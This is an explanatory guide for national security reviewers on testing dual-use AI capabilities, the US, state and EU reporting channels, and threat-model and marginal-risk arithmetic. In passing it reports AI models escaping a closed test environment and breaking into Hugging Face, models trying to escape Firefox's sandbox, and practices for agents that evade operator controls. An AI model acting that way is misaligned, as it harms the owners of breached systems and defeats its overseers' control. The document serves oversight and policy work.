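# Evaluating dual-use AI capabilities for national security reviewers, and using the evidence in release decisions

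## Background: what is being judged, by whom, and for which decision

A dual-use capability is a skill of an AI model that can serve both legitimate and seriously harmful ends. For example, a model that finds security flaws in software can help a program's owner repair them or help an intruder get in. Chemistry and biology raise the same difficulty, since a method for making a useful compound may also make a poison. When a developer builds a model with such a skill, someone has to decide who may use it and on what terms, based partly on tests and partly on facts that governments keep secret.

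In April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to selected organisations but not to the public. One of them was Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. That same month, Mozilla released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 flaws the model had found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of them as high severity, which means that ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Counting flaws from every source, Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month through 2025.

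Attackers have the same kind of AI help. In May 2026 Google's threat researchers reported that a criminal group had used AI to write a working exploit, code that turns a flaw into a break-in. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the exploit bypassed the two-factor login of a popular open-source system administration tool. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning the software's developers did not yet know about it. The group planned to use the exploit on a mass scale, but its own mistakes probably spoiled the attempt, and a patch now exists. Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit* reports that Google thought Mythos was unlikely to be the model involved. Anthropic's limits on Mythos, however sensible, therefore probably had no bearing on the attack.

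In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders over attackers, assuming that defenders can patch and get the patches to users quickly. Small projects may struggle to do this. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, but a volunteer who maintains a small open-source library has no such team. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source organisations to help maintainers respond.

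### The terms

Uplift is how much better a person does a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* defines it more loosely, as help beyond what the person already knows. The looser definition overstates the model's effect. If a test compares the model with the unaided memory of a novice who knows no chemistry, it counts everything the novice learns from the model as uplift, including what a textbook could have taught them.

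Safeguards are measures that prevent or detect misuse, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, checking who holds an account and monitoring use. Developers also add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those they flag as dangerous. These safeguards do not remove capabilities from the model. For example, since 6 October 2026, security professionals who qualify for Anthropic's access programme can get the company's most capable models with classifiers that block less.

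A system card is a developer's published account of its tests and safety judgements for a model. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic published a 244-page card for Mythos Preview without putting the model on sale, which it had never done before. Even a long card may be incomplete, because attackers can read it too and the developer therefore has good reason to leave things out. For many of the flaws that still had no patch, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, which lets it prove later what it knew without revealing it now. A government reviewer may well need the information withheld from the public.

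Weights are the numerical parameters that determine how a model responds to an input. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes them. Anyone can then run and modify the model, nobody can recall it, and a user with modest skill can often remove its safeguards. Government testers examine such models. For example, NIST, the US standards agency, lists an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, in April 2026. But once the weights are published, a test result can only help defenders prepare.

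### Who is involved, and what each of them knows

The developer has the model's training records, its earlier versions, logs of user requests, and the version without safeguards. It knows much less about the people who might misuse the model. For example, it can show that its model writes exploits, but it cannot easily tell whether a particular foreign intelligence service already has better ones.

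In the United States, civilian government testing of AI models is the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department. CAISI tests models with their developers' agreement, and developers frequently provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, so CAISI can compare unreleased models from competing developers, which no single company can do.

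CAISI's British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It tested the offensive capabilities of Mythos Preview, which Mozilla had used to help repair Firefox, and confirmed that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on a network without human direction, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

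Security agencies know the adversaries. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect civilian federal systems and works with the operators of power grids, hospitals and other infrastructure, so it knows better than most what those operators run and how slowly they patch it. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, maintains the country's nuclear weapons. It is the clearest example of why a developer cannot do the whole evaluation alone, because testers can't judge a model's answer about a weapon without knowing the correct answer, and much of that information is classified.

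Some arrangements exist for combining the two kinds of knowledge. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across the government who give feedback on evaluations and may take part in them, and its agreements with developers allow tests in classified settings. In October 2026, CAISI, the NSA and CISA also jointly issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent escapes its operator's controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. What the agencies can learn about a model still depends on the access its developer grants.

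The owners of the software or systems at risk are easy to forget. Mozilla's engineers, for example, probably know better than Anthropic or the NSA which of Firefox's defences would stop an attacker who had already exploited one flaw.

Political officials hold the government's power to act. In October 2026 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on advanced AI. Zee News' *Trump forms 'Super Intelligence Force' to secure US lead in next-generation AI* lists its leaders as the Director of National Intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, who report to the president and his chief of staff. Officials at this level know what else is at stake in a release, including trade negotiations, disputes with the developer and the consequences of a month's delay.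 They are also the furthest from the test results and may read only a summary.

There may now be less separation between testers and politicians. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press in November that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Both accounts are press reports rather than published policy.

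### The decisions

The evidence can inform several decisions. A developer can release a model to everyone as it is, or release it with safeguards. It can restrict access to vetted users, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview to its launch partners and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It can delay release until better safeguards exist; Anthropic planned to try new ones first on a less dangerous model. It can publish the weights, which is the only one of these choices that cannot be reversed. It can also withdraw a model already in use, as Anthropic did in 2026 when the US government ordered it to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That order was unusual because developers in the United States normally make these decisions themselves. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the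 current federal review is voluntary and does not amount to licensing.

### How the American arrangement came about

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, created a US reporting duty that lasted a little over a year. Its text (Federal Register, 2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" mainly by what the model can do. The model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples include helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets.

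A model's abilities are hard to measure before it exists, so the order used the amount of computation in training as a proxy. Until the Commerce Department wrote technical conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Developers can calculate this figure in advance, but it is a poor guide to danger because two models trained with the same amount of computation may have quite different skills.

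Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about their current and planned training, who possessed the model weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for ways to make a system fail or do harm. Until official guidance on red-teaming existed, those results had to include any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software exploits, influence operations and the model's ability to copy itself. The order based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

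President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with the 77 other orders and memoranda listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Developers continued to work with federal testers by agreement.

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) turned it into CAISI, and Lutnick complained of regulation that used national security as a pretext. The department told the new centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, to lead the unclassified evaluations, and to coordinate with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. Tom's Hardware judged that the core work had stayed largely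 the same. It also noted that, as of May 2026, CAISI had no permanent legal standing, so another administration could remake it just as easily. Britain had already renamed its own AI Safety Institute, launched in November 2023, as the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

In June 2026 Executive Order 14409 added a voluntary pre-release review of models with strong cyber skills. Under a later order, US agencies have had to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" since 29 September 2026, though for now the two terms have the same legal meaning, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). CAISI therefore became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but its agreements with developers carry the older abbreviation.

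### Three questions to keep apart

**Can the model do it?** This question is about ability, tested with the safeguards off and the testers trying hard. A weak result from a few simple prompts is little evidence that the model lacks the ability. Mozilla's early experiments with older models produced too many false alarms to be practical, and its engineers got good results only after they had both stronger models and software that let a model run its own test cases and discard the guesses that failed. A strong result may also show less than it seems to. Mozilla rates a flaw as high severity from the way the program crashes, and generally does not build an exploit to check. An attacker usually has to chain several such flaws together to get through Firefox's layers of protection, so the total of 271 flaws is not a count of ways to take over the browser.

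**Can users get the model to do it?** This question is about the model with its safeguards back on. The answer depends on who the user is, because a verified security professional may face fewer blocks than a stranger with a new account. Under the 2023 order's definition, a model counted as dual-use even if its developer had added safeguards. Refusals are weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Showing that it has the ability is also weak evidence that the public can use it. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI, gives some idea of how loosely ability and refusals can be connected. Scale ran about 30 leading models on it, and FedScoop reports that even when a model recognised a question as potentially dual-use, it usually answered. Answering was not always wrong, since the questions were ambiguous by design and many had honest uses.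 More worryingly, the models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already allow. Mozilla said that it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. But there are few such researchers, and The Next Web replied that no human team could have found 271 bugs so fast. Mozilla had also already found an impressive number of unknown flaws with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier and less capable model, so Mythos Preview does not account for the whole change. Marginal risk also depends on the target. Mozilla's logs show AI models repeatedly trying to escape Firefox's protective sandbox by a route that human researchers had used in the past, and failing each time because engineers had since closed it. The same attempts might have worked against a browser without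 that repair.

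## Choosing the reporting channel: what developers tell governments, when, and under what duty

A developer that finds its new model is good at breaking into computers can report this to several government bodies, none of which receives all of the information. The federal channels in the United States are voluntary, while California, New York and the European Union impose legal duties. For each channel, a developer or reviewer needs to know who reports, what triggers the report, what the developer hands over, by when, and what the recipient may do with it.

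### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a review of advanced models, in consultation with NIST and several White House officials. The review covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not include a model that could help someone grow a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

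The process starts with a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of what a model can do in cyber operations. The agencies use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials decide how much a developer learns about its own result. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that a developer may not know in advance whether its model qualifies, and that the public can't comment on the criteria, although it usually can with a federal standard. But secrecy helps keep the test questions out of models' training data, and it avoids giving other countries' intelligence services a list of the skills that worry the NSA.

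The director of the NSA then makes the designation, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials. A developer can ask for a decision while it is still developing the model. NIST is only consulted on the design of the process. Ropes & Gray considers it significant that an intelligence agency leads rather than a civilian one. It expects trouble for foreign developers in particular, because their governments may object to their handing a model to an American signals intelligence agency.

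If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The framework has to include rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. But Section 5 of the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a company that wants a remedy if an official leaks its model's details needs a signed agreement or another law that provides one.

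The developer and the government next choose the trusted partners, the organisations that get the model early. The order gives two purposes for early access, secure innovation and better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure, but no criteria for choosing between applicants. Under a separate provision, CISA is to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. Early access to a very capable model is also commercially valuable, and may give a bank an advantage over its competitors.

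Section 3 ends with a clause that bars officials from using the section to create mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. This gives developers limited protection, because the clause doesn't affect officials' powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models.

The order also covers software flaws that a model finds, as distinct from findings about the model itself. It instructed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the NSA and CISA, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, check that reported ones are real and get patches distributed in order of priority. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested money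 for it in the 2027 budget.

### The 30 days do not run to public release

The 30-day period in the executive order comes before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is also a trusted partner, and the first to get access. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a client memo from the law firm Skadden, also expect developers to release models to partners after the government gets access, rather than immediately to the public. Many accounts instead describe the 30 days as a review before public release. For example, Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, wrote that labs have up to 30 days to submit models "prior to their public release".

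A developer that counts back from its public launch, instead of from its first release to selected partners, can delay the government's access by a month or more. Suppose a company plans to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 May. Under the order, the government could have access from 30 January, 30 days before the first release. If the company counted back from its public launch, it would offer access on 1 April, a month after the banks and power companies had started using the model. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer only ten.

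The order sets no period between the release to partners and the release to the public, but in practice the government has influenced that period. OpenAI planned a public launch of its model GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 but limited it to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The public launch followed 13 days later, on 9 July. The episode is better evidence of what officials may ask for than of what they can demand under the order, because it happened before the framework existed and OpenAI agreed to the request. The Center, a think tank strongly critical of the administration, treats it as evidence that the voluntary review works as licensing.

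Levi and colleagues note that the order has no penalties for companies that stay out, but they think those companies may find it harder to win government contracts or be chosen as trusted partners. They advise developers to test their own models' cyber skills early and to have some staff with security clearances. A company without cleared staff might be unable to discuss its own result.

### What is known of the August framework

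The order left most of the working rules to a framework due by 1 August 2026. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that a White House official confirmed it was complete by then. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The benchmark and the threshold are classified under the order, but the framework is not. The White House has chosen not to publish the framework, and people in both parties have criticised that decision. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only companies in the process will get the details.

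Unnamed people briefed at White House meetings on 4 August described some of the framework's contents to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". This seems broader than the order, which tests for cyber capability. It may be a loose summary of the same test, or officials may want to look at other dangers too. A developer with a worrying result in biology can't tell which from the public record and would have to ask.

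The same sources said the government would hold the model in a high-security environment during the review, limit which employees could use it, and keep detailed logs of who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. They reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This makes the test results more relevant to what users will get, but it leaves less time to fix anything the testers find.

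The framework excludes open-weight models for now, and Axios reports that it explicitly states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, a Daily Signal report, cites unnamed sources who said officials were considering adding these models later. The exemption is awkward for security because nobody can recall published weights, so a review before publication would be more useful for open-weight models than for any others.

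It is also unclear which companies take part. DiMolfetta's (2026) *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reports that in late August the NSA's deputy director declined to name them and wanted access to "all" models. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner also asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter for UK AISI's tests of American models.

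### The agreements with CAISI

A developer can have its model tested by CAISI without waiting for the NSA to designate it. CAISI's agreements are older than the order and cover more kinds of risk. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service, those agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after public release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* said the two earlier partnerships continued under updated memoranda of understanding. NIST said the parties had renegotiated the agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan.

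Under these agreements, the developer gives CAISI the model itself, often without its safeguards, for tests that can take place in a classified setting. CAISI therefore does not have to rely on the developer's account of how hard the developer tried to get the model to perform, as it would if it received only a written report.

The public descriptions of the agreements set no deadline, such as a fixed number of days before launch. CAISI and the developer must agree on the timing, and a company in a hurry could presumably leave very little time. NIST says CAISI may use the results for information-sharing, voluntary product improvements, and a better understanding within government of AI capabilities and international competition, so a developer should expect its results to reach other agencies. Nothing in NIST's description gives CAISI the power to delay a release.

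The coverage is good but incomplete. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that Meta had not signed by 24 June 2026, when the White House was pressing it to submit its models for review. The Congressional Research Service notes that a major developer can also decline the executive order's voluntary review, and that the review's criteria may be too narrow or its period too short to find the risks. It also notes that a government store of sensitive model details and cyber-threat data would be a target for attackers, so it makes sense for a reviewer to ask only for material that could change the finding.

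### The White House accord and the new task forces

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists the accord's four voluntary commitments. Each company is to monitor its models with internal controls during training and deployment, set up a team to oversee those controls, have an outside party assess them, and name an independent committee of its board to receive the reports.

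The reports under the accord therefore go to the company's own board. None of the four commitments involves sending a capability finding to the government, so signing the accord does not replace the NSA review or a CAISI agreement. Meta signed the accord. Microsoft did not, but it has an agreement with CAISI. According to MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*, Trump called the accord "morally binding". In the same article, Bill Wright of the storage company Everpure argued that auditors will need the underlying records, including what data went into training and how the model changed over time. An auditor who sees only the company's written policies could confirm little more than that the policies describe the controls.

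The accord had no firm timetable until 3 December, when administration officials met the signatories. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date they are to announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into technical systems in unexpected ways. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

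Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Trump said the force would reach out to AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence*, 2026). On 5 November the Justice Department added a task force to work with Clayton against foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse American AI (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*). Both bodies may well become important to release decisions, but neither announcement created a new filing for developers. The task force does give companies an obvious contact at the Justice Department if they discover criminal misuse.

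The ten voluntary practices for AI agents that escape their operator's controls provide a separate federal channel for reporting incidents. ExecutiveGov reports that the recommended steps include shutting down the behaviour, confirming that the agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government. Because this channel is for incidents, a developer would have no reason to use it for a model that showed an alarming skill at writing exploits but completed every test without incident.

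### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models exceed a compute threshold. Such a company must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and addresses catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The company may redact details to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, as long as it explains the redactions in general terms and keeps the unredacted version for five years.

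The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, which can include models it has not released. It must do so every three months unless it notifies the office of another reasonable schedule.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't clearly cover a hacker who directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid. The definition covers a model's contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. One kind is expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a company's SB 53 report doesn't mention help for human hackers, that doesn't show that the company tested for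 it and found none.

Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The threshold for a critical safety incident is high. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. They carried out 17,600 hacking actions in a few days, according to the company's analysis as reported by Mitchell. A break-in with no injuries and modest damage would probably meet the SB 53 threshold only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The voluntary federal practices clearly call for notifying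 the government of the same event.

Under California's SB 53, the state can pass incident reports to the federal government, and its attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements about catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not let the state approve or block a release. Much still depends on how officials apply the law, such as how much detail they expect in a summary. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) argues that California's choices will affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

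New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's approach by requiring large developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports, but it sets a much shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services receives the reports. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that operates in both states would be sensible to build its incident process around the 72-hour deadline. Illinois' SB 315 needs a separate check, since a filing that satisfies California or New York won't necessarily satisfy Illinois.

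These state duties stand despite the administration's opposition to state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that the attempts to override those laws so far are an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. Congress could override them by passing one. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which are the subjects of the California and New York laws. In November its Democratic sponsor proposed letting stronger state laws survive. Until a bill passes, a developer must still file any required state report, even if it has already told the NSA.

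### The European Union

The EU AI Act imposes the most demanding duties of any channel here. They apply to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category defined mainly by a compute threshold, though the European Commission can also designate models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission's AI Office can request the technical documentation.

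The Act gives little detail about the form of the findings. That detail is in a code of practice published in July 2025, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory gives the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts the model on the European market. The report describes the model, the evaluations and their results, the safeguards, any reports from independent evaluators, and the company's reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. It must cover risks that include cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim one in the meantime. The AI Office may get the evidence when the model is already on sale, later than the NSA or CAISI might.

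The code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm. A company has two days to make an initial report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten days for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

Unlike the American recipients above, the Commission has express legal power to act against a model. Under the Act, it can run its own evaluation, demand further safeguards, restrict the model's availability on the European market, or withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also covers open-weight models with systemic risk, so a developer that avoids the American framework by publishing the weights of such a model would still have to evaluate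 it under European law.

### Using several channels at once

A large American developer's next model might be able to run a network attack by itself and answer difficult questions about nerve agents. In that case, the developer can ask the NSA about the cyber result, early enough to allow 30 days of access before the first trusted partner gets the model. That review may not cover the chemical result, so CAISI is the safer choice for it, preferably in a classified setting. California requires a public summary at release, and Europe requires a much fuller private report if the model goes on sale there. If the model has found flaws in other people's software, the owners need to know first, whatever happens with the model.

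The company should write all these documents from a single internal record of its tests. Otherwise it may describe a result as reassuring in the public summary in California but as alarming in the classified briefing, and the two sets of officials may later compare the documents. A reviewer who receives only one of the documents should ask which others exist.

| Channel | Who reports | Trigger | What the developer hands over | By when | What the recipient may do |
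|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Developers that choose to take part; open-weight models reportedly exempt | Model may meet the NSA's classified cyber threshold | Access to the model | Up to 30 days of access before release to other trusted partners | Test and designate the model; help choose partners. No licensing power under Section 3 |
| CAISI agreements (voluntary) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | New models, before or after release | Access to the model, often with reduced safeguards | No public deadline | Test, share results within government, suggest improvements |
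| White House accord (voluntary) | Internal teams and outside auditors of six companies | Ongoing monitoring | Assessments of internal controls; no capability finding for the government | Auditor by 31 December 2026; standards by 31 January 2027 | The company's board committee reviews compliance |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices (voluntary) | Frontier developers | An AI agent gets around controls in training or testing | Notice of the incident only | As part of the response | The practices are guidance and add no enforcement power |
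| California SB 53 (law) | Mainly large frontier developers | Release, internal use, or a critical safety incident | Published framework; summary of risk findings; incident reports | At release; every three months for internal use; 15 days or 24 hours for incidents | Share incident reports with other governments; seek penalties |
| New York RAISE Act (law from 1 January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Release or a safety incident | Published framework; summary of risk findings; incident reports | At release; 72 hours for incidents | Oversee compliance; seek penalties |
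| EU AI Act and code of practice (law, with a voluntary code) | Providers of models with systemic risk | Meeting the threshold, sale in the EU, or a serious incident | Notification and documentation; full Model Report from code signatories; incident reports | Two weeks to notify; Model Report by market launch; 2 to 15 days for incidents under the code | Evaluate, restrict, withdraw or recall the model; impose fines |

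## Setting the question and the threshold before testing

No test can answer "Is this model dangerous?", because the answer depends on who uses the model, what they want to do with it and what they could have used instead. Two officials with different attackers in mind can disagree about what the same score means. Before testing, the developer and the reviewer therefore need to agree on a narrower claim that a result could support or refute. They also need to agree on what to do if the result is unclear, which it often is.

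### Building the threat model

The usual way to find such a claim is to build a threat model, a description of who would do what harm, by which steps, and where the AI model would help. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains that the company first looks for the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then works out the smallest set of abilities a model would need to make them possible.

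The following example is invented, and so are all its numbers.

1. The actor is a criminal group of five people who can run other people's hacking tools but can't write good ones.
2. Their goal is to lock a regional hospital's computers and demand a ransom.
3. To do this they have to get into an employee's account, use it to take control of the main servers, and lock the systems before the staff notice.
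4. The bottleneck is the servers. The group gets into an account in 80% of its attempts. It then takes control of the servers in 30% of those cases, and locks the systems in 50% of the cases where it controls the servers. The whole attack works 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 12% of the time.
5. The group can already use published exploits, stolen passwords and the AI models now on sale. The 30% includes all that help.
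6. The new model might write exploits for the particular software on the servers, and so raise the 30% to 40%.

If a model wrote scam emails that got the group into an account every time, the attack would still work only 15% of the time. With perfect help on the servers, it would work 40% of the time. The test should therefore concentrate on the servers, even though perfect scam emails might look alarming in a demonstration. It might check this claim, which the results could show to be false: "With the model, people with this group's skills take control of the main servers of a simulated hospital network in at least 40% of attempts, compared with 30% using the tools they have now."

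The bottleneck can change. If a later model made the servers easy to reach, the group's main difficulty would be locking the systems before anyone noticed, and the testers would need a different test. The model may also open a route to the servers that nobody included in the chain.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold with nearly all of these parts. The actor is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading programmes. Its goal is a new chemical or biological weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The tasks run from designing the agent to spreading it, and the bottleneck is expertise that perhaps a few hundred people worldwide have. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of these specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it can substitute for that specialist.

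A threat model can be realistic and still fall outside a company's framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that locks one hospital's computers would fall far below that threshold. OpenAI also tracks a danger only if it is plausible and measurable, if nobody could already cause the same harm without advanced AI, and if the damage would be immediate or impossible to repair. The company decided that political persuasion did not meet these criteria and handles it under other policies. Reviewers therefore can't use a clean result under the framework as evidence about propaganda.

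### Working out the marginal risk

A simple formula estimates marginal risk, the extra risk that comes from a release:

added expected harm = number of attempts × change in probability of success × harm per success

Suppose that groups like the one above attempt 100 attacks a year, that each successful attack costs a hospital $5 million, and that the new model raises the chance of success from 12% to 16%. The model would then add an expected four successful attacks a year, or $20 million in annual harm.

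More testing would narrow only one of these numbers. If the testers can establish that the true change is between three and five points, the answer lies between $15 million and $25 million. The number of attempts is much less certain. If it could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 a year, the answer could range from $2 million to $200 million. In this example, another month of hacking tests would help the reviewer little, and a call to CISA, the police or a company that insures hospitals would probably help more.

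The formula also uses the same number of attempts before and after the release, but a model that makes attacks easier may attract more attackers. If attempts doubled to 200, the expected harm would rise from $60 million (100 × 0.12 × $5 million) to $160 million (200 × 0.16 × $5 million) a year. The release would then add $100 million a year in expected harm, five times the first estimate, even though the test result is the same.

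The calculation is much less reliable for biological weapons, because so few people have tried to make one that there is hardly any record from which to estimate the number of attempts. OpenAI accepts that past experience is a limited guide here, and that it may need strong safeguards against harms that have never happened. A range with its assumptions stated shows this uncertainty better than a single figure.

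### The baseline problem

A serious objection to comparing each new model with the models already on sale is that each approved model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small increases can add up. Suppose that with the tools of 2023 the group took control of the servers only 10% of the time, and that three models released since then have raised this to 20%, 30% and 40%. The chance that a whole attack works has risen from 4% to 8%, 12% and 16%, and each release has added $20 million a year. A reviewer who treats anything under $25 million a year as minor would have approved all three models, although together they added $60 million a year.

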